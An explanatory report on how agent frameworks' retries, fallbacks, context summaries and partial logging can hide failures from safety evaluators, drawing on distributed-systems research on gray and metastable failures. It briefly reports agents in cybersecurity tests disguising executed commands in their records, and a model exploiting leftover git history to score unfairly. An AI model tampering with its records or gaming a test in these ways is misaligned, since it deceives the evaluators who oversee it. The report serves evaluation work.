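# How agent frameworks can hide failures from safety evaluators

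## How an agent framework works and what an evaluator sees

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a command. The program, called an agent framework, builds the text that the model receives, runs the tools that the model asks for, handles errors and keeps track of what has happened so far. Many writers call this program a harness or a scaffold, but they disagree on how the two terms differ. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one contributor's complaint that the explanations he heard at a conference never agreed.

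Companies, researchers and government institutes test agents to learn what they can do and whether they will do harm. The evaluator is the person or organisation that draws conclusions from these tests. Evaluation software, a separate program from the agent framework, sets the tasks, runs the agent, stores the record and computes the score. The evaluator therefore sees the model's behaviour only through software, and information can be lost at several points.

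Suppose a test puts an agent on a server whose disk is nearly full, asks it to free up space and forbids it to touch the backups. The result is "no harmful action" because the grader, the part of the evaluation software that computes the score, searched the stored record for a completed deletion of a backup and found none. This result has at least three possible explanations. The model may have left the backups alone. It may have ordered the deletion, but a broken tool never carried it out. Or the deletion may have gone through but was not recorded. The result is good news about the model only in the first case, and the record as described cannot show whether that is what happened.

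Evaluation software can lose records. The change log for Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists a fix for a bug that dropped records of commands run on the test machine. While one task was suppressing its own records, those of other tasks were lost too. Agents can also interfere with the record. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests of July 2026, in which agents shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from those executed. Investigators found such spoofing, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

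Tests of ability have the same gap. IBM and UC Berkeley observe that an agent's 14% success rate on ITBench, a benchmark of enterprise IT work, shows that the agent failed, but not whether it forgot the context, invented a command or never stopped.

### The agent loop

An agent framework is built around a loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Other developers can embed this loop in their own programs through a package called the Agent SDK.

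Each pass starts with the context, the text that the model receives. The framework assembles it from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the output of earlier tool calls. The context grows as the agent works. When it approaches the model's limit, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation.

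The model then replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request containing a function's name and arguments, and it has no effect until software outside the model runs the function. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the developer's application receives the call, executes the code, and sends the output back to the model with the original prompt and the tool definitions.

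Before running anything, the framework parses the model's reply to determine which function to call and with what arguments. It may also check the call against a list of permissions. If a rule denies the call, Anthropic's SDK returns a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

If the call passes, the tool runs and the framework often edits the result. It may cut long output or turn a program error into a sentence. According to UK AISI's *Agent API*, Inspect by default forwards expected errors, such as a missing file or a timeout, to the model so that it can try to recover. The framework then adds the result to the conversation, and the loop begins again.

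The loop normally ends when the model replies without a tool call. It can also end because the agent reaches its limit on turns or spending, or because an error interrupts it. Anthropic's SDK gives each of these endings its own label, but records a refusal by the model in a separate field for the reason the model stopped writing. A program that reads only the main label therefore cannot identify a refusal, which may be what a safety test is meant to detect.

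*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of frameworks on medical tasks, formally defines a framework as a triple of procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). At step *t* the system is in state *s*ₜ. *C* selects the context *c*ₜ from that state, the model *m* draws a reply from the distribution π*ₘ*(· | *c*ₜ), and *U* turns the reply into the next state by routing tool calls, checking outputs and making any auxiliary model calls. The loop continues while *T*(*s*ₜ) = 0. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), and the grader scores its whole trajectory between 0 and 1.

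The model enters this scheme at only one point. All of its input passes through *C*, and its reply has effects only through *U*, so a fault in either procedure can change the score even when the model is unchanged. In this report, "state" means everything that carries over from one step to the next: context, memory, files, settings and the condition of outside systems.

Real frameworks vary widely around this core. UK AISI's *Custom Agents* fits a minimal loop into about twenty lines of Python, then suggests changes such as filtering tool calls before they run or urging the model to continue after it stops. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven use this kind of plain loop as their main structure, but 11 combine several kinds of control, such as an inner cycle that runs the tests and prompts the model for another repair. The agents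 have between 0 and 37 tools, and across them there are seven strategies for shortening an overlong context. Two agents built on the same model may therefore give it quite different text and handle its replies differently.

The evaluator usually gets a trace, the stored record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results. Many sources call this a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, Anthropic's word for one run of a task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists only the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. That list is closer to what a trace reliably contains, but even some basic items are optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used tracing standard, makes tool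 definitions "Opt-In". Without them, an evaluator reviewing the server test could not confirm that the framework had offered the model a tool for deleting files.

### One tool call through six layers

In an example where nothing goes wrong, the model decides to remove an old build file from a cache folder on the same server, which the instructions allow, and asks a shell tool to run `rm /srv/cache/old-build.tar`. The call involves six layers, which are parts of the system that each have access to different information about events. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the reference page for the events that Inspect can store, shows roughly what a record could hold at each layer.

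**Model interface.** The framework sends the context to the model's provider and receives the tool call. Inspect has fields for the input messages, available tools, settings, output, number of retries and any error. It can also store the raw call to the provider and whether the reply came from a cache of earlier answers. Tools, summarisers and graders may call models during a run, as well as the agent under test. Current versions of Inspect label each call with its origin.

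The framework parses the request, checks that the rules permit it and passes it on. An approval record can show who approved the call, whether the approver changed it, and why. Even in a healthy run, the calls that the model proposed, the approver saw and the tool executed can differ. For example, Inspect's memory tool rewrites a file path when it resolves it. UK AISI warns that in some logs from Inspect versions before 0.3.277, the approved call does not match the recorded one.

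**Tool.** The shell tool runs the command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Inspect can record the function, its arguments, its result, any error and how many bytes it cut from the output. For the sandbox, it records the command, its numeric exit code and up to 100 lines of output. In the example, `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the tool returns empty text. A tool that has lost its connection may also return empty text, and the exit code can help an evaluator tell the two cases apart.

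**State.** The framework adds the model's message and the empty result to the conversation and builds the next context from them. Inspect can store these changes as a list of differences between the old and new state. This layer covers what the software carries forward, so an evaluator has to check the condition of the server separately.

**Environment.** The file is gone and the disk has more free space. Listing the folder's contents before and after would show that the file is missing. Sandbox records cover only commands that pass through the evaluation software, so a script that an agent left running in the background could later change files without leaving a record. A standard example from Anthropic shows why evaluators should check the environment directly. An agent can end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

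**Grader.** The grader confirms that the backups are still there and free space has increased, so it awards a pass. The record can include the score, the target and whether the score was final or intermediate.

The same six layers can now be laid over the puzzle of the "harmless" run.

| Layer | The model left the backup alone | The tool broke | The deletion went unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | No request to delete it | Request to delete it | Request to delete it |
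| Framework | Nothing to pass on | Passes the call on | Passes the call on |
| Tool | No deletion runs | Error, timeout or empty result | Command succeeds, but its record is lost |
| State | No deletion in the history | Error text or empty result | Empty result |
| Environment | Backup present | Backup present | Backup gone |
| Grader | No completed deletion found | No completed deletion found | No completed deletion found |

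The grader's row is identical across all three columns. An evaluator can use two other rows to tell the cases apart, the one showing what the model asked for and the one showing whether the backup still exists. This can be harder in practice, because the model might have written a cleanup script several steps earlier, so that no single request looks like deleting a backup. The evaluation software might also have reset the server before anyone inspected it.

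### Model, agent and product

An evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model, the agent or the deployed product. The model is the trained network, which different frameworks can share. The agent, in the strict sense, is the model together with a particular framework. The deployed product is the agent as customers use it, with its production settings, permissions and safeguards. Published scores often name only the model, but Gertler and colleagues argue that such a score belongs to the combination of model and framework. There is evidence that the framework has a large effect on scores. In one benchmark cited by *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of framework shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

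Safety results can also differ between a research setup and a product. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI reported from preliminary experiments that its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assigned scope could fall more than a hundredfold on one evaluation when the models ran with a production framework and system prompt.

Whether a framework fault invalidates a result depends on whether the evaluator is judging the model, the agent or the product. Suppose a parser discards any tool call containing an unusual file path, including the model's call to delete a backup. It would be wrong to conclude that the model does not try to delete backups, although the agent will not delete that backup as long as nobody repairs the parser. Whether the product is safe depends on whether it ships with the same parser, which an outsider may be unable to find out. Rombaut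 could not include Claude Code in the source-code study because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source, and left out Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot Workspace because their code was not open to inspection either.

Anthropic advises that the agent in a test should work roughly as the production agent does, which is sound advice for judging a product. An evaluator who wants to know what the model itself tends to do may prefer a simpler framework with fewer places where a request can be lost, but should then be more cautious about drawing conclusions about the product.

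### Why frameworks hide detail

Developers have good reasons to want little of this information. Someone building a travel assistant wants the trip booked and would rather not write code for every dropped connection. Anthropic's SDK lets the model repeatedly call tools and receive their results "without yielding control back to your code". The SDK emits messages during this process, but a program that needs only the final answer can ignore all but the last. Much of the detail that evaluators miss was available at some point, but someone reasonably chose not to keep it.

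Frameworks may also handle errors themselves. When an attempt (one request to a model or tool) fails, the framework may automatically make another, called a retry, or switch to a different model, provider or tool, called a fallback. Dreadnode's *Errors & retries*, the documentation of another agent framework, lists the temporary faults (rate limits, timeouts, server errors) after which the framework silently repeats the same model call without counting it as another step. A single step in a trace may therefore represent several attempts.

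Vendors also have a commercial reason not to describe a framework in full, since doing so exposes design choices they may regard as proprietary. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge this while arguing for disclosure.

The details a framework discards can be the ones a safety evaluator needs. If a model refuses a request twice and complies on the third attempt, hiding the refusals spares a customer a nuisance, but it leaves an evaluator with a record of only the compliance. This could happen in practice, because in March Meridian Labs (2026), whose software runs Claude Code inside tests, made up to three retries after a refusal the default. Software engineers have terms for such problems. A leaky abstraction is a simplified interface whose hidden details still affect the result, and a gray failure is a fault that users experience while the monitor reports a healthy system. The broader term is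 silent failure, which is a failure that leaves no usable error signal for the person or program relying on the result.

### Two directions of error

A fault can make an agent look safer or weaker than it is, or more dangerous or more capable. Low scores from faulty tests are well documented. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results could not be reproduced exactly because they depended on chance. With the bugs fixed and a less constrained framework, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effect of changing the framework from the effect of fixing the bugs, so the example shows how much a faulty setup can lower a score,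 but not how much of the error came from the framework.

Scores can also be too high. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to a set of files) that earlier runs had left in the environment. One benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, made some scores too low and others too high. The instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost points and did worse than models that ignored them.

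In the server example, shortening the context could make the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the rule about backups appears at the start of a long conversation, and the framework replaces the early messages with a summary that omits the rule. If the model then deletes a backup, the grader correctly reports a forbidden act. That is a fair finding about the agent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores rules, because the rule was no longer in the text it received by then.

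The same fault, such as a broken shell tool, can make an agent look weak in a test of ability and harmless in a test of safety. Evaluators probably look less hard for it in the safety test. One researcher examined the tasks after a disappointing score of 42%, but "no harmful action" is the result most people hoped for, so they have less reason to investigate it.

A run is invalid if a technical fault prevents any conclusion about the model's behaviour, and it should count as neither safe nor unsafe. Evaluation software catches some of these faults. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains that Inspect still writes a log when a task fails with an error, can retry the failed evaluation while keeping the completed samples, and lets the evaluator set how many samples may end in errors before the whole evaluation fails. These features only help when the fault raises an error. If a broken tool returns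 empty text instead, the run is counted as an ordinary result.

A technical fault does not always make a run invalid. If the shell tool crashed just as the model issued the command to delete the backups, the run still shows what the model chose to do, as long as someone saved the request. If the tool crashed at the first command, when the model was only trying to list the files, the model never found the backups, and the run contains no evidence of what it would have done with them. The backups are intact after both runs, so a grader that checks only the disk would mark both safe.

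## What distributed systems teach about hidden faults

Backups can survive a test because the model was cautious or because its shell tool crashed, and an evaluator who checks only the backups can't tell which happened. Engineers of distributed systems, whose parts run on several machines and communicate over a network, have dealt with this kind of ambiguity for decades. Their work is useful here partly because most agent frameworks are distributed systems. The model usually runs in a provider's data centre, the framework on another machine and the tools on a third.

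### Remote calls that look local

In the early 1990s many software designers wanted to hide the network from programmers. They wanted calling a function on a remote machine to look exactly like calling one in the same program, with the underlying system handling delivery. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argued that this could not work, because remote calls differ from local ones in four ways.

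The most obvious difference is latency. A remote call then took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. Memory access also differs, because programs often refer to data by a pointer, the address of a location in their own memory, and that address isn't valid on another machine. Concurrency is harder to manage, since calls arrive from several machines at once and no single operating system puts them in order. The last difference is partial failure, in which one machine or network link stops while the rest keep running.

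Waldo and colleagues accepted that clever engineering might one day hide the differences in latency and memory access, but they thought it was logically impossible to hide the differences in partial failure and concurrency. On a single machine, either a failure stops everything or the operating system detects it. A distributed system has no component that can determine what failed and inform the rest, so the caller can't tell a broken link from a crashed machine. The caller also can't tell whether the request never arrived or the remote machine did the work and only its reply was lost.

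All four differences apply to tool calls. The model writes what looks like an ordinary function call, but if a deletion times out, it may or may not have happened. A file path is like the pointer, since it can be correct inside the sandbox and wrong on the host machine. Concurrency arises when several agents edit the same folder.

The paper shows how a sensible repair can hide a fault, using an imaginary programmer whose application puts jobs in a queue and keeps crashing on timeouts. He makes it retry until it succeeds. The timeouts almost disappear, but some jobs now run two, three or four times, which he notices only in the results. This happens because several of the requests that timed out had reached the queue. The queue cannot recognise the duplicates unless each request carries an identifier, and the standard interface has no place for one. An agent framework that retries a "send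 payment" tool after a timeout could likewise make duplicate payments that show up only in the results.

The paper's real example is NFS, the Network File System made by Sun Microsystems, where all four authors worked. NFS lets a program open, read and write files on another machine with the same commands it uses for its own disk. Before network file systems, these commands failed only for rare reasons, such as a full disk or a disk crash, and many programs weren't written to handle any others. An administrator using NFS had to decide what should happen to those programs when the file server became unreachable.

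When an NFS server stops responding, a program using a "soft mount" receives an error. Programs that do not expect one can easily corrupt their files, and administrators failed to prevent this by tuning the timeouts and the number of retries. With a "hard mount", the program waits until the server returns, so one crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some with no apparent connection to it, and the cause was very hard to trace. Hard mounts were nevertheless almost universal by 1994. Waldo and colleagues concluded that no better implementation could solve the problem, because the file commands were designed for systems in which partial failure did not exist. They also called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced. It worked on small networks where a human administrator could detect failures and clean up after them.

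Agent frameworks face much the same choice. By default, Inspect passes expected tool errors to the model, which resembles a soft mount. The model has to handle the error, and how it does so becomes part of the behaviour being tested. Dreadnode silently retries failed model calls, which is closer to a hard mount. The retries don't disturb the model, but they take time, and an evaluator may never learn that a call failed.

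### What an interface should reveal

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and essayist, popularized a name for the general problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), which holds that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". His main example is TCP, the protocol that gives internet programs a connection that seems reliable. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose packets or deliver them out of order, and it hides the losses by resending packets. But the connection still slows down when the network is overloaded, and resending doesn't help if someone cuts the cable. Programmers therefore still need to understand what lies beneath an abstraction when it fails.

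The leaks in abstractions that Spolsky describes usually annoy someone, who then investigates. Evaluators are less likely to notice a leak that affects only the score. If slow replies from an overloaded provider use up an agent's time limit, the record may show only an unfinished task, with no sign of a network problem.

One response is for modules to hide less. In *Beyond the Black Box* (1996), the computer scientist Gregor Kiczales argued that a module should sometimes let its users see and adjust its strategy for doing its work. An operating system, for example, needs a strategy for which data to keep in fast memory. Keeping whatever a program used most recently suits most programs, but it works badly for a database that reads a huge file once from beginning to end. When a module hides its strategy, programmers write awkward code to get around it. Kiczales proposed two interfaces, one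 for using the module and another for controlling its strategy, so that most users could ignore the second.

He was mainly concerned with performance, but his design suits agent frameworks well. A developer who wants a trip booked can use the simple interface and never think about retries. An evaluator can use the other interface to read the retry policy or turn it off. However, a setting such as "up to three retries" only shows what the framework may do. To judge a particular run, the evaluator needs a record of what the framework did.

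In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that only the programs at the two ends of a communication have enough information to perform a function such as error checking completely. Checks in the layers between them can improve performance but cannot replace the final check at the ends.

They illustrated this with a network at MIT whose gateways, the computers linking its parts, verified every packet on each hop. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory. Every hop passed its check because the damage occurred between checks. Programmers who trusted the network repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through this gateway, which corrupted some of them. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

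For agents, the argument supports inspecting the environment after a run, as in the flight-booking example, instead of trusting a chain of "success" messages. A safety test also has to examine the request the model wrote, because a fault anywhere between the request and the environment can make one a poor guide to the other.

### Gray failure

Much of the engineering that keeps large systems running assumes that a component either works correctly or stops, which is called the fail-stop model. This makes recovery fairly simple, because the system can treat a silent machine as stopped and switch to another. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) reported in *Gray Failure* that most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, did not fit this model. The components seemed to be working while they dropped packets at random, ran short of memory or failed on some disk operations.

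They defined the problem by who can observe it. Their model has an observer, which monitors a system, and a number of apps, meaning any programs or people that use it. Differential observability is a disagreement between them about whether the system is working. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The other combinations have names too:

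| | Every app finds the system healthy | At least one app finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | Healthy, or a minor fault not yet felt | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash or other detected failure |

A fault can move between the categories in this table. AWS's *Gray failures* describes an event that starts gray, is detected, becomes masked, and may turn gray again. It warns that the event will probably recur until someone fixes the root cause.

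One Azure case shows how the disagreement can arise. Azure rents out virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. A program inside each virtual machine, the guest agent, regularly sends a heartbeat signal to a host agent on the same computer, and the host agent reports to a central controller. If a virtual machine crashes, its heartbeat stops and the controller restarts it. In the incidents that Huang and colleagues describe, a virtual machine lost its network connection but kept running. The heartbeat did not depend on the network, so the controller recorded the machine as healthy and took no action, even though customers could not log in. According to Adrian Colyer's summary, *Gray failure*, nobody began a repair until a user reported the problem, which left long gaps between the first harm and the fix.

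An agent test can have the same arrangement. Evaluation software might check that a sandbox is running by sending it a command from the host, while the agent's search tool depends on the sandbox's internet connection. If only that connection fails, the check keeps passing but every search comes back empty.

A different Azure case shows why small faults matter more in large jobs. Data centres send traffic through a set of core switches. If a switch crashes, the network routes around it, so extra switches make the system more reliable. If a switch instead drops packets at random, the network typically keeps using it. Now let a request, such as a web search, split into *m* smaller messages, each of which passes through one of *n* switches chosen at random. A single message misses a given faulty switch with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. All *m* messages miss it with that probability raised to the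 power *m*, so the chance that the request meets the faulty switch is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

If one of 16 switches is faulty, a request that sends one message passes through it about 6% of the time. The chance rises to 48% for ten messages and 96% for fifty. A search engine that has to wait for all fifty answers is therefore slow almost every time, while a simple web server on the same network is rarely affected.

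Adding switches can make a request more likely to hit a faulty one. A request of fifty messages passes through about 15 different switches on average if there are 16, and about 25 if there are 32. If each switch independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of hitting at least one faulty switch rises from roughly 14% to 23%. For a request of a single message, the chance stays at 1%.

Long agent runs are similarly vulnerable. If one in fifty tool calls silently loses its result, and the losses are independent, about 10% of five-call runs contain a lost result, compared with 64% of fifty-call runs. A dashboard would show a 98% success rate for tool calls. An evaluator comparing short tasks with long ones might attribute the whole decline in performance to the model, when part of it comes from the tools.

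Engineers can also blame the wrong component for a failure. Azure keeps its virtual machines' disks in separate storage clusters, so a storage or network fault can cut a machine off from its disk and crash it. If no monitor catches the underlying fault, the computing cluster's monitor may attribute the crash to the virtual machine. Teams have blamed one another for such crashes because nobody had clear evidence of the cause. In an agent test, evaluators are most likely to blame the model because it produces the final answer.

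Colyer wondered whether gray failure was simply "inadequate monitoring", noting that a website's owner can send it requests like those from real users. According to the paper, however, a cloud provider has too many customers, with too many different uses, to observe the system as each customer does. This argument is weaker for an evaluator, who knows the tasks in advance and could send a tool call with a known answer along the same path as the model's calls. But such a probe may reveal a disagreement without showing which component caused it. A monitor's position also matters, because one deep in the system can miss what users experience, while one close to users may miss faults that retries have masked.

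### Failures that outlast their cause

Retries can hide a fault, and under heavy load they can also keep it going after its original cause has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. It begins when a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, briefly overloads a system that was coping but had little spare capacity. The overload creates extra work, such as retries, which keeps the system overloaded after the burst ends.

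*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and then retry, up to five times. Traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then drops back to 5. The system recovers if the server's queue can hold only 35 requests, but if the queue can hold 150, the system does not recover in the remaining half hour.

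A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time its client has given up and sent another. The server is then working on requests that nobody is waiting for, and retries can turn five new requests a second into as many as thirty attempts. With a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, which is within the time limit, so clients get their answers before giving up and the backlog clears. An engineer who arrives after the burst finds normal demand and a server running at full capacity, with no sign of what triggered the overload.

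In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common such failures are. They looked for a temporary trigger, a "sustaining effect" that continued after the trigger had gone, and typical remedies such as turning traffic away. They found 21 cases in public reports and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Most of the public outages with a known length lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. At Amazon Web Services, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

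Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect. The paper's text lists 11 of the 21 public cases, or 52%, and its table marks retries in a twelfth, the Amazon outage of December 2021. The study shows that retries often prolong failures of this kind, but not how often they do harm in general, because companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents, some of the reports were too vague for more than a "plausible" classification, and retries were among the signs the researchers searched for.

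The Twitter case shows how a sustaining effect can mislead the people trying to stop it. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in a core service and filled the computers' memory, so the computers spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unneeded memory. This slowed the requests further. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the trouble began, yet the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after they restarted it. Huang and colleagues report that similar incidents had happened many times, and that engineers had responded to whichever symptom they noticed, by speeding up other services, changing memory settings or adding servers. These measures made the failure harder to trigger but did not remove the feedback loop between the backlog of requests and garbage collection.

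### When health checks mislead

In a recent Azure Front Door outage, a well-designed safety system passed on a fault. The service directs internet traffic to customers' websites from more than 200 locations. When a customer changes a setting, the change goes to a few test locations first and then outward in stages. It advances from each stage only if health checks show that errors and delays are within strict limits. When a rollout is complete, the system also updates a "last known good" copy of the settings, which it can restore in an emergency.

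*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how a sequence of changes on 29 October 2025 produced settings that the servers could not process safely. The servers loaded them without difficulty. The crash came later, when a background process cleaning up old settings hit a bug in the code that tracks which data is still in use. By then every health check had passed, the settings had spread worldwide, and the faulty version had replaced the last known good copy. When a server's main process crashed, the whole server stopped handling traffic, and reloading hundreds of thousands of settings took about 4.5 hours.

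The checks worked as designed, but they measured health before the fault could appear. Microsoft's main remedy was to make servers finish all processing, including the part that used to run in the background, before reporting success. Faults of this kind now show up within ten seconds at each stage. The extra caution slowed rollouts. After the outage, a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole world instead of five to ten, though Tiwari and colleagues expected further safeguards to bring the time down again.

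An agent framework can make the same mistake with a tool that starts a job in the background and returns "success" at once. If the framework saves a checkpoint at that moment, the state it saves for later recovery may be broken.

Health checks can also mark working components as faulty. On 29 September 2026, a service behind Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models, became overloaded in the Sweden Central region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the overload began when a routine update cleared a cache, which raised traffic to the service to about 20 times its normal level. The service's instances ran out of network connections. Each instance had to connect to a database to pass its health check, so those without a free connection failed the check and restarted. This left fewer instances to handle the traffic, and retries from other services added to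 their load.

Almost four hours after customers first had trouble, engineers confirmed that the database itself was healthy. Adding computing power did not help. Service began to recover only when they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection. For nearly six hours, requests to the models failed intermittently or took longer than usual. An evaluation run in the region that afternoon could have collected timeouts and half-finished tasks unrelated to the model's abilities.

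### How far the analogy goes

Much of an agent framework is itself a distributed system. A request to a model provider crosses a network and can partially fail like any other remote call. A retry can duplicate a payment whether a person or a model requested the payment. The lessons from distributed systems apply well wherever one layer masks a fault in another. An evaluator can use the table of gray failures almost unchanged by treating the evaluation software as the observer and the model as one of the apps.

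The comparison with distributed systems is weaker here because a model's output is random. Distributed systems have random faults too, but a database query normally has one correct answer, and repeating the query is a reasonable way to get it. A model may answer the same request differently each time without any fault. If it refuses a request and then complies on a second attempt, both replies are evidence about the model, and the second is not a correction of the first.

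Randomness also makes faults harder to diagnose. When a database query fails and then succeeds on a second try, an engineer has some reason to suspect a temporary fault. When an agent deletes a backup in one run and leaves it alone in the next, the cause may be a broken tool or the randomness of the model itself. If a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of runs, twenty runs of a working test will show no such action about 36% of the time, so an evaluator cannot tell from a clean batch whether something in the framework has broken.

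The definition of gray failure also fits agents imperfectly because it relies on an app that finds the system unhealthy, and a language model may not treat an error as a problem. An ordinary program that receives an empty reply where it needs a number will often crash, which gets attention. A language model can accept the empty reply as a fact about the world, or turn an error into a plausible story. If a broken tool returns nothing and the model concludes that a folder is empty, neither the observer nor the app has registered a problem. The case then falls in the "healthy" corner of the table, so nobody will look for it.

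Models may also interfere with the evidence, as agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests when they disguised their commands. In distributed systems theory, a component that behaves arbitrarily is called a Byzantine failure, and some systems guard against it by comparing answers from several independent copies of the component. Comparing copies of the same model offers little protection against a tendency they all share.

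Cloud engineers and safety evaluators differ most in what they want to know. A cloud engineer wants to keep a service available, so Huang and colleagues count a fault that users never notice as successful fault tolerance. For a safety evaluator, the same masking can hide the behaviour that the test was meant to find. An agent can also do harm while every component works perfectly, and no health check will detect that. Once a service recovers, its customers can resend their failed requests, but an evaluator still has the scores from the hours when the service was broken and has to decide which of those runs to discard.

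## How automatic retries and fallbacks change a test

Agent frameworks handle many faults during a test by retrying, so evaluators never see those faults. Retrying keeps the test running, but the reply in the trace may be the model's second or third. Whether that matters depends on why the framework retried and what it repeated.

### Four kinds of second attempt

Programmers use "retry" for several different operations. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for the Python agent framework Pydantic AI, distinguishes eight layers at which a retry can happen, five of which are invisible to the model. It helps to distinguish four kinds of retry when interpreting a test.

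| Kind | Trigger | What happens again | What usually reaches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending a request | Lost connection, rate limit, server error or timeout | The same model receives the same request, and may answer it afresh | The reply that arrived, sometimes with a count of retries |
| Asking the model again | An empty reply, or one the framework cannot parse | The model writes a new reply, often after seeing an error message | Often both replies and the error message |
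| Running a tool again | An error or timeout in the tool | The same action, with no new decision by the model | Often only the last result |
| Switching model or provider | An outage or a refusal | A different model or provider answers the request | The successful reply, ideally with the name of the model that wrote it |

A timeout doesn't show whether a request arrived. If it did, resending it produces a second answer, which may differ from the first because a model samples its text, as a 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co points out. Answers can differ even with random sampling turned off. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) had models always choose the most probable next word, yet only 12% to 58% of their responses were identical from run to run, since small rounding differences on the provider's machines can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable.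 The judge's verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

When a framework retries a request, it often includes the reason it rejected the previous reply, so the model is answering a different prompt. Pydantic AI keeps the rejected tool call and the feedback in the message history, where an evaluator can find them. But if the model runs out of retries, the run stops with an exception, and the last rejection appears only in that exception.

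"Tool retry" means different things in different agent frameworks. In LangChain, the retry component repeats the same call without returning to the model, so an action the model requested once may run more than once. In Pydantic AI, a tool retry sends the error to the model with a request for a corrected call, so the tool runs again only if the model requests it.

Switching models can change what a test measures. LangChain's documentation shows how to send a request to GPT-6.1 Sol after Claude Sonnet 5.5 has refused it. If the replacement complies, the agent has complied even though the model under test refused. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project found that providers also sometimes change the model behind a name, even when no framework is involved.

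Anthropic offers a similar switch on its own servers. Its recent Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can choose to have declined requests passed to another Claude model within the same call. The response names the model that answered and lists each attempt, so an evaluator who saves those fields can see the switch. But if a classifier interrupts a reply partway through and the developer isn't streaming the output, the response leaves out whatever the declined model had written. The evaluator then can't tell whether that model was complying or refusing when the classifier stopped it.

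After a fallback, later turns of the conversation may go straight to the replacement model for about an hour, so much of a long run can come from a model the evaluators didn't mean to test. The number of refusals can also depend on how busy the service is, because the API returns the original refusal if the replacement model is overloaded.

### What frameworks do by default

Default settings differ considerably between frameworks. The entries below come from the Pydantic and LangChain documentation, OpenAI's *Models* (for the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK), and UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* (for Inspect).

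| Software | Default behaviour | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | Usually 3 attempts per model request, made by the provider's own package; 1 retry each for tool calls and final answers | Nothing in the message history for resent requests; rejected tool calls and answers stay in it |
| LangChain | 3 attempts for model calls or tool calls, if the developer adds the retry component | An error message after the last failure |
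| OpenAI Agents SDK | No retries of model requests by the SDK's runner unless the developer sets a policy | A reason for each retry, if the policy supplies one |
| UK AISI's Inspect | Unlimited retries of model requests after recoverable errors | A count of retries for each model call |

Leaving out a framework's retry component doesn't necessarily turn off retries. A LangChain support article explains that the OpenAI and Anthropic packages beneath the framework each retry twice by default, so a developer who sets a 30-second timeout may wait 90 seconds. Other frameworks add retries for particular faults. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies* describes up to six attempts when a provider rate-limits requests, with pauses totaling about two minutes.

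Retries at different layers multiply. Pydantic gives the example of an agent that may make three requests to get an acceptable final answer. The provider's package tries each of these up to three times, and the network component beneath it sends each try up to twice, which makes 18 requests in the worst case. Fifteen of them would not appear in the message history or count toward the framework's request limit.

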